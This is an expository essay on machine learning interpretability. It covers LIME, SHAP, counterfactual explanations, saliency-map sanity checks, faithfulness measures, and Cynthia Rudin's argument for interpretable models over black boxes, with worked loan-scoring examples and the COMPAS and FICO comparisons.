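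*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether interpretability helps people use a model well, as well as work out its outputs. In four experiments with 3,800 people, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. In the first experiment, some saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half of each group could see the weights, and the other half saw only the model's estimate. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two models gave the same estimates for those used to compare the groups, so any difference came from how the researchers presented the model.

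People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its estimates. Those who saw all eight weights of the eight-feature model were worst, behind even those who saw no weights. But on ordinary apartments, people who saw the two weights followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box. Not following it more closely made their estimates less accurate, since the model's estimates were better than their own on average.

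The researchers had also deliberately included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see this weight corrected the estimate less than people who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices closer to the American average.

In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, it returned, except among people who read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The researchers attribute the difference to the numbers on the screen distracting people from the apartment, which fits the effect of the warning. The participants were lay people working with one kind of model, so loan officers might do better. The researchers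 had found the model's weakness by reading its weights, so visible weights can help someone look for faults even if they hinder someone estimating prices.

Fewer features don't help with every task either. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features affected whether people could tell which model was more accurate. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that predicting a model's output is different from being able to state its rule, though the two often went together in that study. Of 14 participants who had fully correct explanations and could state the rule, 12 also predicted the output correctly at least 80% of the time.

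### The model and the person

Whether a model is interpretable depends on both the model and the person trying to follow it, and experiments suggest it also depends on the person's task. The type of model isn't enough to settle the question, since a decision tree with four leaves is much easier to follow than one with a thousand. The reader matters too, because a statistician can follow a logistic regression that a clerk can't.

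*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) reaches a similar view by separating explanation from understanding. Its example is an 18-layer neural network that sorts mammograms by breast tissue density. The network's weights and the numbers that make up an image are enough to deduce how it sorts that image. By a standard account in the philosophy of science, this deduction is an explanation, and it remains one even if more layers make it longer. But complexity can prevent understanding, which depends partly on the reader. Some philosophers object that an explanation nobody understands doesn't count as one. Erasmus and colleagues reply that people can explain things they don't understand, and often do while they are learning.

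On their account, interpreting means turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. Sometimes this only means replacing a symbol v with "radiologically white tissue". The lender cannot do this with a and b, which are unnamed. Interpreting can also mean putting the same content into another form. They point out that a person may understand one version but not an exactly equivalent one, just as someone may understand an English sentence but not its translation. Anna's score, tree and rule list all give the same decisions, but some people will find one of them much easier to understand than the others.

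*How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), a study of how people read loan and fraud rules, supports this. Whichever of four forms a rule took, participants correctly said how a given condition affected the prediction in 92% to 100% of their answers. AI researchers preferred point-based forms like Anna's score in 72% of their assessments, while people who worked in finance and risk did so in 29% and more often preferred what the study calls a directional rule.

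For Erasmus and colleagues, replacing a network with a simpler model that only approximates it also counts as interpretation. Their use of "interpretable" therefore covers many black boxes with post-hoc explanations, and is broader than the strict sense of explainable AI. One can accept that understanding depends on the reader without accepting this broader use of the term.

Whether a person can follow a model depends on the reader only up to a point. Lipton allows that people may disagree about what counts as a reasonable time to work through a model, but suggests that the disagreement might span only several orders of magnitude. A patient reader might get through ten thousand weights where another would give up, but no one will work through a network with billions of parameters by hand.

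## Explanations made afterwards for a black box

A lender that uses a network too large to work through by hand usually relies on post-hoc explanations of its decisions. The lender leaves the trained model unchanged and runs a second procedure on it. This procedure may alter the inputs and record the outputs, measure how the output responds to tiny changes, or build a simpler model that imitates the network. The network still makes the decisions, so removing the second procedure would not change any applicant's result.

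A surrogate is a model built to imitate another. *Explaining Any ML Model?* (Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic method, which is to train a simple model on many inputs paired with the complex model's outputs. Because the surrogate learns to predict those outputs rather than the true answers, a good surrogate for a bad credit model repeats its mistakes. Simpler surrogates generally match the original less closely.

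Renftle and colleagues also list seven questions someone might ask about a spam filter. They argue that current methods help answer only one of them, how the filter tells spam from other mail. As Buijsman also notes, these methods mostly leave out how the model depends on its training data.

### LIME and SHAP

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, builds a surrogate that only has to be accurate near one case. It works like this:

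1. Describe the case as a list of parts that a person can recognise. For a text these are words, and for a photograph they are patches of similar pixels.
2. Make thousands of altered copies by removing parts at random.
3. Run the black box on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the less the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a simple model to the outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few parts, so that errors on the most similar copies count most.

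The weights in the sum are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, z is an altered copy, z′ lists the parts it still has, and π(z) is its similarity to the original. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues use to rule out any sum with more than a set number of parts.

"Why Should I Trust You?" describes a test of LIME on a program that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism. The program was right about 94% of the posts kept out of training, but this figure hid a flaw that LIME revealed. The program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

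Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two cases where LIME fails. If a model labels sepia photographs as retro, no list of patches can explain the label, because the tint covers the whole picture. And if the output changes in a complicated way even close to the case, no weighted sum will fit. Users can measure how well the sum matches the black box on the altered copies and show this figure with the explanation.

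SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, is also a feature attribution. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and what they divide is the difference between the output for one case and the average output. SHAP starts from the average and reveals the features one at a time. Each feature gets the change that occurs when it is revealed. Since this change can depend on the order, SHAP averages it over all possible orders:

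φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. M is the total number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the average output when only the features in S are known. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Anna's original three-rule score is simple enough to do this by hand. Suppose 50% of applicants have the income, 20% have a missed payment and 60% have an old account. The average score is then 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.6 = 1.0.

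| Known about Anna | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | |
| She has the income | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| She also missed a payment | −0.4 | −2.4 |
| She also has an old account | 0.0 | +0.4 |

The three contributions add up to −1.0, which is the distance from the average of 1.0 to Anna's score of 0. Any other order would give the same changes, because her score only adds points. (The calculation assumes that the features are independent, so that knowing her income reveals nothing about her payments.)

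The model subtracts 3 points for a missed payment, but SHAP gives −2.4. Both numbers are correct. SHAP compares Anna with a population in which one person in five loses 3 points, so the average applicant loses 0.6 and Anna loses 2.4 more than that. If half of all applicants had missed a payment, SHAP would give −1.5, although the rules and her score would be the same. An applicant with no missed payment gets a contribution of +0.6, even though the rules contain no such bonus. A clerk who took −2.4 as the effect of the missed payment would expect Anna to score 2.4 points more without it, when she would score 3 more.

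Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with three properties. First, the attributions and the average output add up to the model's output. Second, a missing feature gets an attribution of zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes more, regardless of which other features are present, its attribution never falls. Each extra feature doubles the number of sets of features in the exact calculation, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

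### Different models with the same attributions

These properties don't guarantee that somebody can work out the computation from the attributions. Suppose one lender gives 4 points to applicants who have both a good income and an old account, and nothing for either alone. A second lender gives 2 points for each. If A is 1 for a good income and B is 1 for an old account, and each is otherwise 0, the scores are 4AB and 2A + 2B.

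An applicant with both features gets 4 points from either lender. For simplicity, we compare her with somebody who has neither feature, rather than with the whole population. At the first lender, revealing her income first adds nothing, and her account then adds all 4 points. In the other order, her income adds all 4, so the average is 2 for each feature. At the second lender, each feature adds 2 in either order, so each feature's attribution is 2 at both lenders.

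If she then loses her income, her score falls to 0 at the first lender and to 2 at the second. With a cut-off of 1 point, only the first lender would now refuse her, which she could not have predicted from the attributions.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind. It applies to any method that meets two conditions. First, the attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. Second, if the model has no interactions between features, the method must treat each feature as if it were alone. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, a similar method for neural networks.

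An example with a single feature illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose a lender's score depends only on income, an applicant who earns 40,000 gets 2 points, and the average applicant gets 1. The SHAP attribution for income is then +1. It would be +1 whether the points go up or down as income rises past 40,000, provided the lender's points for other incomes keep the average at 1. Bilodeau and colleagues show that any behaviour near a case can be combined with any attribution by adjusting the model's outputs further away.

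In the worst case, someone who has only the attribution can do no better than a coin toss at judging whether raising a feature would raise the output. Their chance of being right about a model where it would, plus their chance of being right about a model where it wouldn't, is then at most 1, which is the total for a coin toss. A positive attribution therefore doesn't mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't mean that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of clinical trials in which researchers had concluded from Shapley values near zero that some entry criteria made no difference to patients' survival.

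The theorem concerns the worst case among all the models that a flexible type of network could represent, and attributions might be more reliable for the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether attributions could predict how raising a feature's value would affect the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradient methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images. For linear models, all the methods describe the behaviour correctly.

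The proposed remedy is to choose a precise question and then run the model many times to answer it. In an example with ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of the cases in which the output reacts to a small change, with no false alarms, as long as the model's output never changes too steeply.

Another remedy is to give credit to groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups avoid the problem. At the first lender, the 4 points would go to income and account age together, so the applicant would see that she needs both.

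### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a loan applicant who earns £30,000 and learns that the lender would have offered the loan on an income of £45,000.

In training, the data stay fixed while the learning algorithm adjusts the model. To find a counterfactual, one keeps the model fixed and adjusts the input instead. Wachter and colleagues search for an altered case x′ that minimises

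λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real case, y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance between the two cases. They increase λ until the output is close enough to y′.

The answer depends heavily on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. The network predicted a result well below average for one black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. They then searched for the nearest student with an average prediction. With ordinary distance, this was a white student with a grade average of 5.3 and an exam score of 28.9. When they scaled each feature by how much it varies, it was a white student with a grade average of 3.4 and an exam score of 33.4. They recommend a distance measure that tends to produce explanations in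 which only a few features change, since these are easier to understand.

Neither answer is much use to the student, because race can't be changed and a grade average of 5.3 is outside the normal range. But they did show that the network gave black students lower predictions because of their race. Wachter and colleagues warn, though, that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the things the decision depends on.

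One clear advantage of counterfactuals over surrogates is that anybody with access to the model can check them. Finding the smallest change can be very hard, but checking a given change takes a single run. If Anna's lender removes the missed payment from her application, runs its network again and gets an approval, it is exactly true of the network, however many parameters it has, that she would have got the loan without the missed payment.

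A true counterfactual can still be useless as an explanation. With images, the same kind of search often finds barely visible changes that make a network give a completely different label. Researchers call these changes adversarial perturbations and use them more often to attack networks than to explain them.

### Saliency maps

The usual explanation for an image is a saliency map, a feature attribution drawn as a picture that highlights the most important pixels. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the network's score for a label such as "bird" would change if a pixel changed slightly. These maps look noisy, so researchers have developed variants. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients at points between a blank image and the real one. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values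 as it works backwards through the network, and Grad-CAM uses the gradients at a late layer.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) explains why the common practice of judging these maps by whether they look sensible doesn't work. If the map for a picture of a wolf highlights the snow, the map may be wrong, or the network may really be relying on the snow. A map that highlights the wolf could also be wrong, because the network may still be using the snow.

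*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests that don't rely on a map's appearance. One replaces a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on the learned parameters should change. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, and from its combination with Grad-CAM, hardly changed. With Integrated Gradients, a bird was still visible after several layers were randomised, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

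In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its label. They also found that some saliency maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without using a trained model or training data.

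Later researchers have argued that the result depends on the images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a version of the test that combines several objects in one picture, and Guided Backpropagation passes it. The case against that method is therefore less settled than it first seemed, but the edge detector still shows that a convincing picture proves little.

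Some developers now run the randomisation test as a routine check. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports that randomising the last parts of a network that recognises hand signs made its maps almost uniform. This shows that the maps depend on what the network learned, but not that they highlight the right pixels.

### Measuring faithfulness

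An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes. This is easy to test when the model is simple enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any case, and LIME found more than 90% of those features. A large network can't be tested this way, because nobody has a list of the features it uses.

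Researchers can at least compare methods with each other. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed well about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001.

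Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. If Anna earns 40,000, the gradient for her income is 0, because a small raise would not change her points. SHAP gives +1.0, because she gets 2 points for income and the average applicant gets 1. Both values are correct, but they measure different things. This becomes a problem when software presents both as the "importance" of income. Krishna and colleagues also showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

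The same method can also give different explanations. According to earlier research summarised in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), SHAP is sensitive to how developers encode the features, and LIME is sensitive to its own random sampling.

A more direct test is to remove some of the input features and see how the output changes. Two measures are common. Comprehensiveness is how far the output falls when the features identified in the explanation are removed, and a larger fall indicates a better explanation. Sufficiency is how far the output falls when only those features are kept, and a smaller fall is better.

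Both sound reasonable, but they can favour opposite explanations. Suppose a lender gives 2 points for a good income and 3 points for having both an old account and a clean payment record. An applicant with all three scores 5. One explanation of her score names her income, and another names her old account.

| Explanation | Score without the named feature | Score with only the named feature |
|---|---|---|
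| Income | 3 | 2 |
| Old account | 2 | 0 |

Removing the account lowers her score more than removing the income does, so the account is the better explanation by comprehensiveness. But the income alone gives her 2 points and the account alone gives her none, so the income is the better explanation by sufficiency.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such reversals are possible between these two measures, and between each of them and a third, infidelity, which measures how badly the attributions predict the effects of altering the input. Measures also disagree in practice. In a comparison from *DeepFaith* (2025), plain gradient maps had a lower infidelity error than a version of SHAP (0.004 against 0.038), but a worse average rank over ten measures of faithfulness (13.2 against 4.2).

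Some measures favour particular methods by design. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that one of them checks whether the attributions add up to the change in the output. SHAP's formula guarantees that they do, so it would pass for both the 4AB lender and the 2A + 2B lender.

Removing features can also create inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with grey holes. The output may then fall because the input is unfamiliar, not because the missing part was important. To avoid this, Hooker and colleagues removed the highlighted pixels from the training images as well and retrained the network. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports that several attribution methods did about as well in this test as a random ranking. But the retrained network is a different model, so the test gives only indirect evidence about the original. *Scaling Inherently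 Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes training a model from the start on the kinds of altered input that its explanations will use.

LIME and SHAP test a model on altered copies of an input, many of which don't look like real data. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* cites work showing that someone can exploit this to hide a biased model behind harmless-looking explanations. A dishonest lender, for example, could use a biased model on real applications as long as it behaved well on the altered copies.

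Recent results for SHAP and LIME are mixed. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested both on models of California house prices and of wine quality. On a scale where random attributions get about 0, SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 for the houses, but only 0.29 and 0.31 for the wine. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) altered 116 features inside a language model and compared the effects with SHAP's attributions. The correlation was 0.26 to 0.28 for how much a feature mattered, but the paper found no reliable relationship for whether the feature pushed the output up or down. SHAP and LIME clearly capture some information about these models, but how much depends on the model and the data, and a user who has only the explanation can't tell how much it captures.

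Some instability may be unavoidable. When two features nearly always go together, as income and savings might, equally accurate models can rely on either one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can then be faithful to each model, stay the same across models and order every feature. A lender that retrains its model might therefore have to give Anna a different main reason, even if both explanations were faithful.

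Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use measures for evaluating explanations, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. The field has no agreed standard. Shanklin and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct measure of faithfulness, because the term doesn't specify what someone takes the explanation to mean or which changes to the input matter. They argue that people should decide both based on what the explanation is for.

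### What a partial explanation can do

Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box must be partly wrong, since a perfect one could replace the black box. This is a strong argument against treating a surrogate as if it were the model, but it doesn't apply to counterfactuals or exactly calculated SHAP values. A counterfactual can be perfectly accurate because it covers so little. An exact SHAP value is also accurate, but it can be misread. Anna's missed payment does put her 2.4 points below the average on that feature, but it would be a mistake to conclude that she would gain 2.4 points without it.

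Even a surrogate that is partly wrong can be useful. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, draws on the philosophers Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik to argue that surrogates only need to be "true enough" of the models they represent. Scientists often rely on such approximations. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, but it predicts the pressure of ordinary air very well, and engineers know that it fails at high pressures and low temperatures. A LIME explanation is most like the gas law when its user knows how well the weighted sum fits the model and how far from the case being explained it still holds.

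Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether such an explanation could help people spot a bad model. They deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it had labelled a wolf. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations of the same pictures, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. All the students had studied machine learning, and some may have noticed the snow because they were looking a second time. Still, the students could decide not to trust the classifier even though the explanations left out nearly everything about how it worked.

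For other narrow questions, direct experiments on the model may work better than any attribution. A regulator who wants to know whether a lender's network penalises people born abroad could run it on thousands of real applications, then run it again with only the birthplaces changed. If the scores drop, the network uses birthplace. If they don't, it may still use something closely related, such as how long the applicant has had a bank account in the country, and the regulator would have to test that separately.

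## The argument for using interpretable models instead

Experiments on a lender's network can answer a regulator's narrow questions, but the lender still has a black box. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that lenders, courts and hospitals should mostly do without one. The 2019 version of *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* makes a case that comes down to four steps:

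1. An explanation that always matched the black box would make the black box unnecessary, so the explanations people actually use must sometimes be wrong.
2. When a decision can cost people their freedom or their health, a wrong explanation is unacceptable.
3. For most such decisions, an interpretable model of similar accuracy exists.
4. So people should use the interpretable model.

Most of the dispute is about the third step, which depends on the results of building and testing both kinds of model. But the first two steps also need some correction.

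### Does an exact explanation have to be the model?

A surrogate that always matched a lender's network could replace it, as Rudin argues. But the two might still reach their outputs in different ways, just as Anna's score and the equivalent rule list do.

Rudin makes a similar point about COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores. This model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and ProPublica alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS doesn't seem to be linear and may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that misrepresents their effects can give weight to race to compensate. She would rather people called such models "summaries of predictions"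 than explanations.

Other explanations, such as counterfactuals, can be exact without covering the whole model, as *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) also notes. Rudin's own paper contains a supporting example, in which a lender's model consists of hundreds of conditions, each of which is enough for a refusal. One condition is a recent late payment together with a high share of late payments overall. For an applicant who meets it, that single line is a complete reason for her refusal, whatever the other lines contain. Rudin counts this model as interpretable because the line is part of the computation. But if someone proved that the same two facts guarantee a refusal from a neural network, that explanation would be just as true, although such proofs are much harder to find for networks.

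The first step of the argument holds only for surrogates meant to stand in for the whole model. Rudin replies to people who favour counterfactuals that an exact answer to one question isn't enough. A lender might tell an applicant to cut her debt by $5,000 and increase her savings by half, even though she would find it easier to get a job that pays $500 more a week. The lender doesn't know which is easier for her, and she may not know either until she tries. If she could see the whole model, she could look for the easiest route herself.

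A judge has a similar problem with COMPAS, which ignores the seriousness of the current crime. The judge is supposed to consider that separately, but may not know that the score leaves it out. A counterfactual about the defendant's age wouldn't reveal this. On this reply, the problem with explanations is that they are incomplete, which is a weaker objection than saying they are wrong, but easier to defend.

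### When a wrong explanation matters

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, where an occasional mistake does little harm. In high-stakes decisions, even one mistake may be unacceptable. Rudin adds that if a surrogate agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong. Users who can't tell which explanations are wrong have little reason to trust any of them.

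Some philosophers doubt that high-stakes decisions need explanations. Buijsman discusses Alex London's argument that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. They had good evidence that it did, and London thinks people should judge algorithms by the same standard. Buijsman replies that a diagnostic model replaces the doctor's judgement, not the drug, and that doctors can give reasons for their judgements. This is only partly convincing, since a doctor could also say that they trust the model because it has been right about similar patients.

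A model's good track record doesn't show whether a clerk has typed a particular patient's details correctly. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs. If clerks got 1% of them wrong, and the errors were independent, about 73% of the forms would contain at least one mistake. With three inputs the figure would be about 3%, and the person concerned could check them in a few seconds.

Scott Robbins argues that anybody able to judge whether a model's reasons are acceptable could write those reasons down as rules and skip the machine learning. Buijsman replies that people can recognise a cat, or a good driver, without being able to write down the rules they use.

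Rudin concedes that an imperfect explanation can be better than none. One network that read X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared in the image and described the X-ray equipment, not the patient. She writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed the problem.

The second step is therefore best read as a comparison. If an interpretable model and a black box are equally accurate, they make about the same number of wrong decisions, but the black box adds wrong explanations. The choice is harder when the black box is more accurate. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants a year, and its network is right about 74% of them while a simple score is right about 72%. The score would make 200 more wrong decisions. But if the lender explained the network with a surrogate that agreed with it 90% of the time, the surrogate's decision would differ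 from the network's for 1,000 applicants, and its explanations for them would be wrong. Rudin's argument includes no rule for weighing bad explanations against bad decisions, so a lot depends on whether the gap in accuracy is real.

### Three rules against COMPAS

The best-known evidence that it often isn't comes from Broward County in Florida. A learning algorithm called CORELS produced this rule list from the county's records:

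1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

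With λ at 0.005, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error rate by at least half a percentage point. Trying every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, but CORELS can prove that huge groups of lists don't contain the best one and skip them. On the Broward County data, it finishes in under a minute.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares rule lists with COMPAS, counting a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of arrest. Over ten rounds of testing on people excluded from the training data, the rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. Results varied by nearly two points from round to round, so neither method was clearly more accurate.

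The comparison says less about complex models than people sometimes assume. COMPAS isn't a machine learning model. Experts designed it, and according to Rudin its documentation suggests that people could follow it if the company disclosed it. It is a black box because it is secret. The rule lists also had the advantage of learning from people in the same county. What the tie does show is that courts could replace a secret formula with more than 130 inputs by something that fits on an index card, and lose no accuracy on these data. (Either way, they would be wrong about a third of the people.)

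A test on loans comes closer to the question. In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO released data on borrowers and held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, report how various models did at predicting who would default:

| Model | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|
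| Random forest (many trees that vote) | 69.7% |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% |

Here too, the results varied by about two points between rounds, so their order means little. A single decision tree with seven leaves also got about 72%. One team ignored the instruction to build a black box, entered an additive model, and won one of the prizes.

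The borrowers in this dataset seem to have been unusually risky, split evenly between those who defaulted and those who didn't. Rudin and colleagues find this encouraging because interpretable models did well on a hard problem. But when nobody can predict much better than 73%, a complex model has little room to outperform an interpretable one.

### Why a simple model might exist

Rudin has a theory of why such ties are common. The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which several people give conflicting accounts of a murder. The Rashomon set contains all the models of a given kind that come close to the best one:

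R = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + ε }

Here F is the kind of model, L(f) is the error of model f, f\* is the model with the lowest error, and ε is the extra error one will accept. Anna's lender had 1,331 possible scores. If the best one makes 200 mistakes on the old records and the lender accepts up to 210, the Rashomon set is every score with 210 mistakes or fewer. One of these might ignore the age of the account, so the clerk would have one less thing to check.

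A large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. Every model can be treated as a point in space, with models that give similar outputs close together. If every complicated model is within some distance δ of a simple one, then a set large enough to hold a ball of radius δ must contain a simple model, because there is one within δ of the ball's centre. That model is in the set, so it is about as accurate as the best. If the set has room for ten separate balls of this size, it contains at least ten simple models.

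*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) treats a large Rashomon set as a guarantee, under suitable assumptions, that simpler accurate models exist. The main assumption is that simple models come close to the complicated ones, which is plausible for trees because a shallow tree can often approximate a deeper one. But "simple" in the proof only means belonging to a more restricted class of models. A polynomial of degree five is simpler in this sense than one of degree nine, but a layperson could not follow either. The proof also doesn't show how to find the simple model.

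The theory predicts large Rashomon sets when outcomes are noisy, meaning that people with the same features often have different outcomes. Suppose 70% of a group of applicants repay their loans, and nothing the lender knows about them helps predict who will. The best possible model predicts that all of them will repay, and is right 70% of the time. A very flexible model could memorise which past customers defaulted, perhaps by their postcodes, and classify every past customer correctly. Among new applicants, it would in effect pick 30% at random and predict that they will default, so it would be right about 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

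*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) describes how an analyst who finds that a flexible model does poorly on new cases switches to a simpler kind of model. Within that simpler kind, a larger share of the models do nearly as well as the best one, and some of them are likely to be simpler still.

In August 2026, Rudin told Scallan (2026, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*) that her group had results showing "under very general conditions" that simple models perform as well as complex ones when the data are noisy. Noise makes it statistically harder to tell the two apart. She said she had turned to proofs because people wouldn't accept the experiments. The 2024 paper makes a narrower claim, describing the link between noise and large Rashomon sets as proved "in specific cases". The amount of data must also matter. A lender with ten million records can detect patterns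 that would be indistinguishable from chance in ten thousand, so a more complex model might be worth having.

The same theory explains why replacing a black box can be easier than explaining it. A surrogate has to imitate the network's outputs, which contain no noise because the same applicant always gets the same score. It has to reproduce every irregularity in the network's behaviour, including those caused by accidents in the training data. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity for surrogates. A tree with seven leaves could predict defaults as well as a network does and still imitate that network poorly.

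Rudin's interest in the subject began with a project to predict failures in New York's power grid from repair tickets and cable records dating back to the 1880s. She told Scallan that a black box recommended repairs that made no sense. When she showed the engineers simple models instead, they found mistakes in the data, and accuracy rose well above what the black boxes had achieved. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms had differed by 1% at most, so the gain came from people correcting the data, which a benchmark can't measure. Post-hoc explanations might have exposed some of the same mistakes, as LIME did with the posts about atheism.

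### What newer benchmarks show

Simple models have done less well in other comparisons. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores on seven datasets, using a measure that averages over the possible outcomes and has a maximum of 1. On three, the better of logistic regression and a decision tree came within 0.03 of the best black box. On another dataset, boosted trees scored 0.638 and the decision tree 0.448.

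Rudin would probably object to the models chosen for comparison. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) argues that people who find a trade-off have often tested only linear models and old-fashioned trees. In a linear model, for example, the risk of reoffending can only rise or fall steadily with age, whereas in an additive model it can fall through early adulthood and then level off. The network that *XNNTab* proposes, which it classes as fully interpretable, scored 0.634 on the dataset where the tree did so badly. But being able to name a network's internal features, as *XNNTab* aims to do, isn't the same as being able to work through its calculations.

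Studies that test for a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability tend to find a small one or none. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 tasks from drug research, in which opaque combinations of models were only slightly more accurate than trees and rule lists. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* cites work by Kruschel and colleagues on additive models as strong evidence against a trade-off.

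Black-box models have meanwhile improved. A pretrained tabular model is a neural network trained on a huge number of tables, mostly artificial, before a lender uses it. The lender gives it the old records and the new applicant's data, and it produces a prediction without further training. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the first version of one such model, TabPFN, could handle 1,000 records, while a recent competitor is built for a million. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a May report by the model's developers, states that over the previous year these models had replaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on small and medium-sized standard benchmarks.

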